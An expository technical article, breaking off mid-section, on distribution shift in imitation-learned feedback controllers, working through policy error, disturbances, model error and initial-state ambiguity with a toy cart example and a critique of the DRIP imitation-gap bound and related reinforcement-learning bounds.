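# Policy error, disturbances, model error and initial-state ambiguity as sources of distribution shift in learned feedback controllers

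## How a learned controller reaches states outside its training data

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or a drone's flight controller, measures what a machine is doing and adjusts the machine's inputs in response. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule that links measurement to input from equations of motion. Increasingly, they fit the rule, called a policy, to recordings of a human or another controller doing the job well. A policy learned this way is reliable only near the conditions in the recordings. The machine can end up outside those conditions because of the policy's own errors, outside disturbances, errors in the equations that engineers used for the design, or unfamiliar starting conditions. The resulting difference between operating conditions and those in the training data is called distribution shift. Researchers disagree about whether the four causes need separate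 remedies or whether one policy trained on varied enough data can handle them all.

### Feedback, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

The state of a machine is a set of numbers sufficient to predict its motion, such as a drone's position, velocity and tilt. The input is whatever the controller can set, such as motor thrust. A policy is a function from state to input. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a policy with open-loop control, which replays a list of inputs computed in advance. In its example, a robot crosses a grid towards a goal. Without wind, both methods produce the same path. When wind pushes the robot off course, it misses the goal under open-loop control but still reaches it under the policy, which supplies an action for the robot's new square.

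*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that replaying planned controls works only if the robot starts exactly at the planned state and the model is exact. Feedback relaxes both requirements, but only near the planned path. A controller designed around that path may recover slowly or fail after a large disturbance.

In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn a policy, an expert policy (a person or an existing controller) performs the task while a computer records pairs of states $x_i$ and inputs $u_i$. Ordinary supervised learning then picks the learned policy $\hat\pi$ that makes

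$$\sum_i \|\hat\pi(x_i)-u_i\|^2$$

as small as possible. The sum runs over states that the expert visited. A terrible input anywhere else costs nothing.

Errors matter more for a controller than for a program that labels photographs, because a controller's output helps determine the next state it measures. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) explains that a small error in the policy's output puts the machine in a slightly different state from the expert's. The policy computes its next output from that state, so that output differs too. The change in state can be disproportionately large compared with the original error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes two paths that start at the same point and gradually separate, until the learner is in unfamiliar states where it performs worse.

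*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the error on the expert's own states, which behaviour cloning minimises, from the trajectory error, which measures how far the machine strays from the expert's trajectory when the learned policy controls it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that, across robotics, low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

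*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a board game in which a player steers a peg to strike a ball, shows that a controller's prediction error on expert states can fall without its play improving. A small neural network cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play learned to follow the ball and react when it changed direction, but its peg ended up against the edges of the board, in positions absent from the human demonstrations. In further training runs on synthetic demonstrations, increasing the data from 80,000 to 5 million steps raised the share of variance explained in the expert's actions on unseen expert states from 0.44 to 0.67. The gap to the expert in actual play stayed flat.

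The proposed explanation is that a collision knocks the peg into a region without data, where the policy cannot recover. This is plausible, and it involves two causes, an outside disturbance (the collision) and the policy's failure to recover from it. The flat gap is consistent with accumulating error but does not prove it. Even the best of these policies left a third of the variance unexplained on the expert's own states.

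### The four sources

A formula that Belkhale and colleagues use shows where a shift can enter. Write $\rho_t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$, $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the policy chooses input $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that the machine then moves to $s'$. Then

$$\rho_t(s')=\int \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_{t-1}(s)\,ds\,da .$$

The controller begins from a distribution of initial states, and the distribution of states at each later time step depends only on the previous distribution, the policy and the machine's response. A shift must therefore come from the initial states, the policy or the response. The response can differ from what was expected either because outside forces act on the machine or because the equations used to model it are wrong.

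Policy error is the difference between the learned policy's control input and the expert's in the same state, and the shift it causes is called policy-induced shift. A disturbance is an external force on the machine, such as a gust or a knock. Model error is the difference between the nominal model and the true system, which is the real machine with features such as worn bearings or an unknown payload. The nominal model is the known but imperfect set of equations of motion on which the controller is based. Initial-state ambiguity means that the starting states in operation follow a different distribution from those in the demonstrations, or an unknown one.

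In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) argue that disturbances, model error and initial-state ambiguity would each move the states even if the learned policy copied the expert perfectly, so they object to blaming every shift on the policy. They call the joint effect of these uncertainties uncertainty-induced shift. The usual measure of failure is the distance between the state trajectories that the learned policy and the expert produce. It is called the imitation gap, which suggests that poor copying is the only cause. Separating uncertainty-induced shift from policy error leads to an inequality that bounds the contribution of each.

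A second distinction cuts across this one. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data can describe but not remove. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, place the two in one equation of motion, which in discrete time reads

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+B\big(u_k+H_\mu(x_k)\big)+\big(A_\sigma+B_cH_\sigma(x_k)\big)\Delta w_k .$$

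The matrices are known. $H_\mu$ is an unknown force that depends on the state, $\Delta w_k$ is a random kick, and $H_\sigma$ is the unknown part of how strongly such kicks act. Both $H$ terms count as epistemic, and only the kick counts as aleatoric. For example, uncertainty about how hard the wind typically blows is epistemic, while uncertainty about the next gust is aleatoric. A disturbance is not always aleatoric, however. A steady push of unknown size comes from outside the system, but a short recording would reveal it, and in this equation it would be part of $H_\mu$, along with the model error.

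The scheme leaves out faulty sensors because it assumes that the controller reads the true state. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also titled *Physical AI*, lists measurement noise alongside disturbances and model uncertainty, and remarks that such signals can have similar effects yet require different remedies. This is textbook advice for classical controllers, but whether it holds for learned ones is disputed.

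### Stability and distance

How much an error matters depends on what happens to it afterwards. In some systems a small deviation dies out within moments; in others it grows. Incremental input-to-state stability is the property that a difference in starting state fades and that a bounded difference in inputs causes only a bounded difference in states. Zhang and colleagues use an exponential version. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be two trajectories of the same system with inputs $u_t$ and $v_t$. For some constants $C\ge 1$ and $0<\rho<1$,

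$$\|x_t-y_t\|\le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1-y_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\|u_k-v_k\| .$$

The first term is the initial difference, which shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at every step. The sum adds up the differences in input, weighting recent ones most heavily. If the inputs never differ by more than $d$, the sum stays below $Cd/(1-\rho)$ however long the system runs. When the system already runs under a policy, $u$ and $v$ are whatever is added to that policy's output, so a learned policy can be treated as the expert policy plus an error.

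*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) ranks this as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. Such an assumption usually describes the machine, or its nominal model, under the expert's control. The same machine may not have the property under the learned policy.

Contraction is the closely related property that any two trajectories under the same policy approach each other exponentially. In continuous time, with a rate $\lambda>0$,

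$$\|x_t-y_t\|\le e^{-\lambda t}\|x_0-y_0\| .$$

Gahlawat and colleagues assume contraction for the nominal model under the expert policy and obtain incremental input-to-state stability from it.

Both properties compare single trajectories, whereas random disturbances and uncertain starts produce a whole cloud of possible states. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two such clouds are. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand: the distance is the least average distance over which one must carry the grains to turn one heap into the other. In symbols,

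$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\inf\ \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $X$ has distribution $\mu$, $Y$ has distribution $\nu$, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them. With $p=1$ this is the plain average. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use $p=2$, which gives long hauls more weight. All distributions within a given distance of a reference form a Wasserstein ball. Such a ball often serves as an ambiguity set, a set of distributions that someone has proved or assumed to contain the true one.

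### A one-number example

In a simple example, a cart's state $x$ is its signed distance from a mark on the floor. The nominal model is $x'=x+u$, where $u$ is the control input and $x'$ is the next state. The expert applies $u=-0.5x$, which halves the distance at each step. All demonstrations start between −1 and 1, so they stay in that range.

If the learned policy copies the expert except for a constant error of 0.1, the cart follows $x'=0.5x+0.1$ and settles at 0.2, where halving the position subtracts 0.1 and the error adds it back. If the copy is perfect but the floor slopes and pushes the cart by 0.1 at each step, the equation and resting place are the same. Position alone therefore cannot distinguish a biased policy from a sloping floor. The recorded inputs can in this case, because at rest the biased policy sends 0, while the correct one keeps sending −0.1 against the slope. The Shanghai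 team describes a real counterpart, a robot that climbs a hill below its commanded speed because a simple proportional controller produces a lasting force only in response to a lasting error.

The offset of 0.2 matches the bound given by the stability inequality. Here $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, so a constant input error of 0.1 can cause a deviation of at most $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$. If the expert removed only a tenth of the distance per step, the same error would cause an offset of 1, which is at the edge of the training data.

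Random pushes with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 do not change the cart's average path, but they spread its position around that path. The variance $v$ settles where $v=0.25v+0.01$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.115. The long-run shift, measured from the mark with $W_2$, is therefore 0.115. This is smaller than the 0.2 shift from the steady push because random pushes partly cancel each other.

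Model error can change the contraction factor, which a steady push cannot do. If the true system is $x'=1.2x+u$, the expert's rule multiplies the cart's distance from the mark by 0.7 at each step instead of 0.5. The cart still reaches the mark eventually, because this error is proportional to $x$ and vanishes with it, but it takes longer. After five steps from 1, it is at 0.168 instead of 0.031. With 1.6 in place of 1.2, the factor would be 1.1, and even a perfect copy of the expert would drive the cart away from the mark. Here too, a policy error can produce the same motion as a model error. A policy that learned $u=-0.3x$ would also give a factor of 0.7 on an accurate model.

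If the cart starts at 3, the policy is outside its training data before any error has built up. The cart's path then depends on how the fitted function continues beyond 1. If the function extends the expert's straight line, the cart moves to 1.5 and then to 0.75, which is back within the training data. If it levels off and outputs −0.5 for every state above 1, the cart takes four steps to reach 1. If it drops to zero above 1, the cart never moves. All three functions fit the demonstrations equally well, so behaviour cloning provides no basis for choosing between them.

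| Case | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on the nominal model | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Constant action error, or constant push, of 0.1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Random pushes: standard deviation around the expert's path | 0 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| True system $x'=1.2x+u$ | 1 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.168 |
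| Unfamiliar start, policy levels off above 1 | 3 | 2.500 | 2.000 | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Policy error and a disturbance can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. If a steady push of 0.6 acts on the cart, the expert holds it at 1.2. Suppose a learned policy matches the expert exactly up to 1 but levels off at −0.5 beyond that. Once the pushed cart passes 1, it moves 0.1 farther at every step and never stops. Without the push, a cart that starts between −1 and 1 never reaches the states where the policy is wrong. The game-playing peg got stuck at the wall in much the same way.

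### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but guarantees nothing about a system that violates them. Those assumptions can be demanding. Gahlawat and colleagues, for instance, require known bounds on how fast the unknown forces grow with the state. Simulation lets a researcher switch on one source of shift at a time, as in the cart example, and repeat the trial thousands of times with the true cause known. However, a simulator includes only the effects that someone programmed into it. Gao and colleagues note that even randomising its friction, mass and delays leaves out contact effects that it does not model.

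Tests on real machines include those effects whether or not anyone anticipated them. However, the trials are few and several sources usually act at once, although an experimenter can add one known change, such as a weight strapped to a drone. Records from machines in regular operation show which conditions occur and how often, but nobody controls the causes, so an analyst has to infer them. This is not always possible. Gao and colleagues state that data cannot identify physical parameters when different values produce indistinguishable trajectories. Similarly, a log that shows only the cart's position settling at 0.2 is not enough to identify the cause.

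## A bound that splits the total deviation into two parts

We cannot tell from a record of the cart's position whether the policy is biased or the floor slopes. But we can compare the real machine mathematically with hypothetical machines that lack one fault or another. Gahlawat and colleagues do this for a controller called the Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy (DRIP), which adds the outputs of two layers. The first is a policy trained with Taylor Series Imitation Learning (TaSIL), which matches the expert's actions and the rates at which those actions change with the state. The second is L1 distributionally robust adaptive control (L1-DRAC), a feedback layer that estimates unknown forces as the machine runs and counteracts them. They bound the machine's total deviation from the expert by the sum of two numbers, one for each layer.

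### Three systems

The argument needs three systems, written here in continuous time:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expert on the nominal model:}\quad & dx^\star_t=\big[f(t,x^\star_t)+g(t)\,\pi^\star(x^\star_t)\big]dt, && x^\star_0=\xi\\
\text{learned policy on the nominal model:}\quad & dx'_t=\big[f(t,x'_t)+g(t)\,\hat\pi(x'_t)\big]dt, && x'_0=\xi\\
\text{deployed controller on the true system:}\quad & dX_t=\big[f(t,X_t)+g(t)\big(\hat\pi+\pi_a\big)(X_t)+\Lambda_\mu(t,X_t)\big]dt+\Lambda_\sigma(t,X_t)\,dW_t, && X_0=\bar\xi
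\end{aligned}$$

Here $f$ describes how the machine moves without any input, $g$ describes how the inputs act on it, and $\pi_a$ is the correction from L1-DRAC. The unknown force $\Lambda_\mu$ covers model error and steady disturbances. $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of small independent kicks, and $\Lambda_\sigma$ is the unknown strength of those kicks. The force may grow in proportion to the size of the state, and the strength of the kicks may grow roughly as the square root of that size, both with known constants. The starting state $\xi$ follows the distribution $\mathcal D$ of the demonstrations, while $\bar\xi$ follows some other distribution $\bar{\mathcal D}$.

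The middle system is hypothetical. It uses the learned policy with an exact model, no noise and a familiar initial state, so it differs from the expert's system only in its policy.

The expert's system is also partly hypothetical. The demonstrations come from the real machine, and the designer fits the nominal model to them. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the fitted model reproduces every demonstration exactly, and note that any remaining error would add to the bound. This is a strong idealisation, because the real machine is subject to random disturbances and a noise-free model can match its recordings exactly only by fitting the noise.

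### The total imitation gap

The quantity to bound is the total imitation gap,

$$\Upsilon_T=\max_{0\le t\le T}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|X_t-x^\star_t\big\| ,$$

the largest expected distance, over the time horizon $T$, between the deployed machine and the expert on the nominal model. Even a perfect copy of the expert can have a positive gap: on the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, a cart that starts at 1 is 0.24 from its nominal position after two steps.

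Because the two systems start from different distributions, the expectation requires a rule for pairing their starting states. Such a rule is a coupling, a joint distribution of $(\xi,\bar\xi)$ in which $\xi$ alone still follows $\mathcal D$ and $\bar\xi$ alone still follows $\bar{\mathcal D}$. The definition allows any coupling, but the choice affects the size of the gap. For example, if both distributions are uniform between −1 and 1, the gap at time zero is 0 when each start is paired with itself and 2/3 when the two starts are drawn independently, even though the distributions are identical. For any coupling of the starting states, the pair $(x^\star_t,X_t)$ is a coupling of the two state distributions at time $t$, so its average distance is at least their Wasserstein distance $W_1$. An upper bound on the gap therefore also bounds the distribution shift.

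The order of the maximum and the expectation matters too. If a machine follows the expert perfectly except for a jump of 1 metre at one random moment out of ten, the expected distance at any given moment is 0.1 metres, so the total imitation gap is 0.1. But the expected largest distance during a run is 1 metre. The larger number is the relevant one for whether a drone will hit a wall, and the total imitation gap does not bound it.

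### Adding and subtracting one trajectory

To split the gap, add and subtract the state of the middle system:

$$X_t-x^\star_t=\big(x'_t-x^\star_t\big)+\big(X_t-x'_t\big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. This remains true after taking expectations, where it is a case of Minkowski's inequality. The maximum over time of a sum is likewise at most the sum of the maxima. Hence

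$$\Upsilon_T\le \max_t\ \mathbb E_{(\xi,\bar\xi)}\big\|x'_t-x^\star_t\big\|+\max_t\ \mathbb E_{(\xi,\bar\xi)}\big\|X_t-x'_t\big\| .$$

Both trajectories in the first expectation start from $\xi$, and neither depends on $\bar\xi$. A coupling leaves the distribution of $\xi$ unchanged, so averaging over pairs gives the same result as averaging over $\mathcal D$ alone:

$$\Upsilon_T\le \underbrace{\max_t\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal D}\big\|x'_t-x^\star_t\big\|}_{\text{policy part}}+\underbrace{\max_t\ \mathbb E_{(\xi,\bar\xi)}\big\|X_t-x'_t\big\|}_{\text{uncertainty part}} .$$

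The policy part involves only familiar initial states and the nominal model, so TaSIL can address it without any information about the true system. The uncertainty part contains all other sources of deviation.

The derivation uses no property of the machine, the policy or the noise. Any other intermediate trajectory would also give a valid inequality.

The parts need not add up to the total, either. If the cart has a policy error of +0.1 and a slope pushes it by −0.1 at each step, the two cancel and the cart follows the expert exactly, so the total gap is zero. The bound is still 0.4, because the biased policy ends up 0.2 from the expert on the nominal model, and the real cart ends up 0.2 from the biased policy's nominal path.

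### The combined bound

Gahlawat and colleagues then bound each part with an earlier theorem. For the policy part they rely on Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, and for the uncertainty part on Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*. The result is

$$\Upsilon_T\le \rho_{\text{TaSIL}}(\delta,n)+\rho_{L_1}(\delta),$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ is an allowed probability of failure.

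| | As demonstrations $n$ increase | As failure probability $\delta$ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| TaSIL part | falls like $\log n/n$ | grows at most like $1/\delta$ |
| L1-DRAC part | stays constant | grows like $\log^2\sqrt{1/\delta}$ |

If these rates held exactly, going from 100 demonstrations to 1,000 would divide the TaSIL part by about 6.7 and leave the L1-DRAC part unchanged. Lowering the failure probability from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the TaSIL part by 10 and the L1-DRAC part by 2.25.

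Gahlawat and colleagues conclude that the combined controller needs no more data than TaSIL alone, which is correct for the part of the bound that data can reduce. As demonstrations accumulate, the whole bound approaches $\rho_{L_1}$ rather than zero, so a designer who needs a deviation smaller than $\rho_{L_1}$ must improve the model, the hardware or the adaptive layer.

The split is useful in practice because the designer can train the policy once, on data from the nominal model, and add the adaptive layer without retraining. An engineer who moves the policy to a machine with different friction can recompute one term of the bound and keep the other, as long as the nominal model stays the same.

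### Three sources in one term

The uncertainty part still contains disturbances, model error and unfamiliar starts, and the L1-DRAC theorem does not separate them further. In simplified notation, the main part $\varrho$ of its radius must satisfy

$$(1-\kappa)\,\varrho^2\ \ge\ \alpha^2+\Gamma(\varrho)+\epsilon .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the distance between the two starting distributions, $\Gamma$ consists of the terms for unknown forces and noise, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. The number $\kappa$, which must be below 1, measures the strength of unmatched forces relative to the contraction rate. Unmatched forces are those that push in directions the control inputs cannot reach.

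Since $\Gamma$ grows with $\varrho$, the sources amplify one another. A more distant starting state allows a larger radius. The limits on the unknown forces grow with the state, so the forces may be stronger within this larger radius, and stronger forces enlarge the radius again. The starting state therefore does not account for a fixed share of $\varrho$.

Gahlawat and colleagues note in the L1-DRAC paper that when the strength of the noise depends on the state, one cannot in general separate the effect of the known noise from the total uncertainty. Their idealised reference controller, which is given the exact uncertainties, therefore counteracts both.

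### Contraction under the wrong policy

The DRIP proof assumes that the nominal model contracts under the expert policy. L1-DRAC requires its baseline system to contract, and in DRIP that baseline is the nominal model under the learned policy.

A short calculation shows when the property carries over. Let $d(x)=\hat\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)$ be the policy error. Suppose that it changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance and that $g$ has size at most $\Delta_g$. If the expert's system contracts at rate $\lambda$, the learned policy's system contracts at a rate of at least

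$$\lambda-\Delta_g\,\ell ,$$

so the property survives if $\Delta_g\ell<\lambda$. What matters is the slope of the policy error, not just its size. TaSIL makes that slope small along the demonstrations. Farther away, the smoothness assumptions let the slope grow, whereas L1-DRAC requires contraction at every state.

Under the expert, the distance between any two carts halves at each step. Suppose the learned policy again levels off beyond 1, so that its input never exceeds 0.5 in size. Two carts at 3 and 4 then both move 0.5 towards the mark and remain 1 apart. Each still reaches the mark on the nominal model, but the contraction that the L1-DRAC theorem requires is absent in that region.

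*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that the problem also occurs outside such constructions. Even if a machine is stable on its own and under the expert's control, imitating a simple expert with a simple policy can produce errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out prevent this exponential growth.

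Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the DRIP paper. They propose designing the adaptive layer to withstand a policy error that grows linearly with the state as well, but they do not give a proof. If the remedy works, the adaptive layer will handle some of the policy error, and the layers' roles will be less separate than the two terms imply.

### Starting states in the sample

L1-DRAC also needs a known bound on how far the baseline system strays, measured by a high moment of the state, $\mathbb E[\|x'_t\|^{2p}]^{1/2p}$, where $p$ must be at least $\log\sqrt{1/\delta}$. For a failure probability $\delta$ of 1%, this means the sixth moment, which gives great weight to rare large excursions. TaSIL does not provide such a bound.

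Gahlawat and colleagues avoid this by replacing $\mathcal D$ with the $n$ starting states in the demonstrations. The deployed machine may still start anywhere, but the final bound applies to its distance from the expert on those recorded starts, which is not quite the total imitation gap as they first define it.

Contraction under the expert can partly fix this, because expert trajectories from the recorded starts and from $\mathcal D$ then differ on average by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of starts, and this difference fades with time. However, it adds a term to the bound that shrinks slowly with the number of demonstrations $n$. In $d > 2$ dimensions, a random sample generally approaches its source in Wasserstein distance only at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$, so with a four-dimensional state, halving that distance takes 16 times as many demonstrations. The fast $\log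 n/n$ rate would no longer describe the early part of a run.

The learned policy's nominal path is not hard to bound over a fixed horizon. If the known forces grow at most linearly with the state, a bounded set of initial states leads to a bounded set of states. But without contraction, the bound may grow exponentially with the horizon, and a larger bound also increases $\rho_{L_1}$.

### From a probability to an expectation

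The policy part is an expectation over starting states, but the TaSIL theorem behind it (Pfrommer and colleagues) shows only that the gap from one fresh starting state is small with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $n$ is at least of order $1/\delta$. The theorem does not limit the gap in the remaining cases. If 99% of starts lead to a gap of 0.01 and 1% to a gap of 1,000, the theorem can hold for $\delta=0.01$ while the expected gap is about 10.

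The DRIP proof correctly uses the fact that TaSIL bounds the largest deviation along a path, and therefore the deviation at any single time. But this does not turn a high-probability bound into a bound on the expectation, so the policy bound does not follow from the cited theorem alone.

It does follow with one more assumption. Let $G(\xi)$ be the largest gap along the path from $\xi$. Let $L(\xi)$ be the TaSIL loss there, which averages the worst mismatch in action and the worst mismatch in derivative along the expert's path. The single-trajectory theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues implies that $G(\xi)\le C\,L(\xi)$ whenever $L(\xi)$ is below some threshold $L_0$. Now suppose that $G$ never exceeds a ceiling $M$. Then

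$$\mathbb E\,G\ \le\ C\,\mathbb E\,L+M\,\Pr(L>L_0)\ \le\ \Big(C+\frac{M}{L_0}\Big)\,\mathbb E\,L .$$

The last step is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $L_0$ with probability at most its mean divided by $L_0$. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of demonstrations, $\mathbb E\,L$ is at most of order $(\log n+\log(1/\delta))/n$. This requires the family of policies being fitted to include the expert; otherwise the rate is closer to $1/\sqrt n$.

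The claimed dependence on $n$ still holds, and the dependence on $\delta$ improves from $1/\delta$ to logarithmic. However, this requires the ceiling $M$, which limits how far the learned policy can stray on the nominal model. L1-DRAC needs the same kind of limit, and TaSIL does not provide it.

One could instead state the whole result as a probabilistic bound. Each theorem has a version that fails with probability at most $\delta$, so under the other assumptions, the sum of the two bounds would hold at any given moment with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This would avoid the conversion but bound a different quantity from the total imitation gap.

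### One failure, several divisions

Suppose these gaps in the proof were closed. The two parts would still not reveal what caused a particular failure.

The cart starts at 3 on the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, with the policy that never applies more than 0.5. It moves to 3.1, then 3.22, then 3.364, and never comes back. The three faults are that the policy is too weak beyond 1, the model omits $0.2x$, and the start lies outside the training data. Removing any one of them lets the cart recover. The table gives the cart's position after three steps for every combination of faults.

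| Start | Expert, nominal model | Learned policy, nominal model | Expert, true system | Learned policy, true system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.500 | 1.029 | 3.364 |

The gap between the failed run and the expert's run on the nominal model starting at 1 is $3.364-0.125=3.239$. The DRIP split adds an intermediate run, which uses the learned policy on the nominal model and also starts at 1. In that run, the cart never leaves the region where the policy is perfect, so the policy part is zero and the uncertainty part is the full 3.239.

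Inserting the expert on the true system, starting at 3, instead attributes $3.364-1.029=2.335$ to the policy and $1.029-0.125=0.904$ to uncertainty. Both splits are arithmetically correct.

Three faults can be introduced in six orders. Depending on the order, the policy's contribution ranges from 0 to 2.335, the model error's from 0.218 to 1.864, and the starting state's from 0.25 to 3.021. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages each fault's contribution over all six orders, which gives 0.97 for the policy, 0.84 for the model error and 1.43 for the starting state. This average treats the faults evenly, but it does not determine which one an engineer should fix.

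Either layer could fix this failure. An adaptive correction that cancels the extra $0.2x$ returns the cart to the nominal model, where the same policy brings it back to the mark. Without an adaptive layer, a policy trained on starts as far out as 3 brings the cart to 2.1, then 1.47, then 1.029. A partial repair would also bring the cart back, but slowly. The policy could be correct up to 1.25 and hold its input at 0.625 beyond that, or the adaptive correction could reduce the extra term from $0.2x$ to $0.16x$.

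This matters for the claim that different sources need different tools. Under the DRIP accounting, the policy contributes nothing here, yet retraining it solves the problem. In the numerical test by Gahlawat and colleagues, a TaSIL policy lost stability on an uncertain system until they added L1-DRAC. This is evidence that the adaptive layer can restore stability to such a policy, but it doesn't show that broader training would have failed.

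The example does not contradict the DRIP theorem, because this policy violates the theorem's contraction requirement. The ambiguity arises in the inequality that defines the split, and that inequality does not require contraction.

### Earlier splits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, where a program improves a policy by trying to earn more reward, researchers had already separated model error from policy change. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, study a policy that practises on a learned model of the machine. Its return is the expected sum of future rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. If $\eta[\pi]$ is the return on the true system and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ the return on the model, they prove a bound that simplifies to

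$$\hat\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi]\ \le\ \frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\big) .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The model error $\epsilon_m$ and the policy change $\epsilon_\pi$ are both measured in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The model error is measured at the states visited by the old policy, which collected the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest distance between the old and new policies at any state.

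The proof has the same structure as the DRIP argument but a different middle term. Janner and colleagues add and subtract the return of the old policy on the true system:

$$\eta[\pi]-\hat\eta[\pi]=\big(\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi_D]\big)+\big(\eta[\pi_D]-\hat\eta[\pi]\big).$$

The policy change enters both brackets, because the first compares two policies on the same machine and the second compares different policies on different machines.

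The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and both errors at 0.01, it allows a loss of 598, although no return can exceed 100. Errors accumulate in the bound because Janner and colleagues do not assume that the system is contracting. Under DRIP's contraction assumption, old errors fade, which avoids this kind of growth.

Their paper also shows that the choice of middle term can change practical advice. They consider short practice runs of $k$ steps on the model, each starting from a state that the real machine has visited. When they measure model error at the old policy's states, their bound is best at $k=0$, which means not using the model at all. When they measure it at the new policy's states, the best $k$ is positive if the model is accurate enough. The two error terms also influence each other, since in their experiments model error rose as the policy moved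 away from the one that collected the data. It rose more slowly when the model had more training data.

*Trust the Model When It Is Confident (2020)* goes further and dispenses with the old policy. Its bound on the same difference in returns is

$$\eta[\pi]\ \ge\ \hat\eta[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\delta_t ,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the expected model error at the states and inputs that the new policy meets on the model at step $t$. There is no policy term. The drawback is that the recorded data cannot supply an estimate of the accumulated error, because they come from elsewhere. In the bound of Janner and colleagues, then, the policy term is partly the cost of measuring model error where data exist.

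An exact factorisation might seem to avoid these choices. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, consider learning from a fixed set of recordings and a learned model. For a trajectory $\tau$ of states $x_t$ and inputs $u_t$, they divide its probability in the training data by its probability in operation:

$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{operation}}(\tau)}=\underbrace{\prod_t\frac{q(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)}{p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)}}_{\text{model bias}}\times\underbrace{\prod_t\frac{\pi_D(u_t\mid x_t)}{\pi(u_t\mid x_t)}}_{\text{policy shift}} .$$

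The training dynamics are $q$ and the true dynamics are $p$. As before, $\pi_D$ is the policy that collected the data, and $\pi$ is the policy being trained. Luo and colleagues assume that the starting distributions are the same, so they cancel. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that different starting distributions would add a third ratio.

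Luo and colleagues use the two factors to design two reward corrections, one for model bias and one for policy shift, and train a separate classifier to estimate each. Both corrections still act on the training of a single policy.

The factorisation is an equality and does not depend on an order of subtraction, but it compares probabilities rather than distances. For a noise-free cart with fixed rules, the ratio for the failed run would be zero because the training system could not produce that run. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs and the motion makes the ratio usable. With equal noise in both and the starting state left out, the policy factor contributes 74% of the logarithm of the ratio over the three failed steps. Halving the standard deviation of the motion noise lowers the policy factor's share to 42%, even though the cart follows the same path, because a discrepancy of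 a given size contributes more to the logarithm when there is less noise.

Wibowo and colleagues caution against inferring too much from the factors' names. A model-bias ratio different from 1 does not mean that the machine has changed, because the model may have been wrong from the beginning. A policy ratio different from 1 may reflect only ordinary learning. They regard inferring an unknown source from observed behaviour as an open research problem.

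## Proofs about policy error

Of the four sources, policy error has the longest series of theorems. Each relates the learned policy's error on the expert's states to the machine's loss in performance when the policy controls it. That loss can be about as small as the policy's error or exponentially larger, depending on the measure of error, the machine's stability, and what the learner receives besides ordinary demonstrations.

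### Mistakes that multiply

The oldest result treats every action as right or wrong. A task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost under policy $\pi$. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's in a random state from the expert's runs. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+T^2\epsilon .$$

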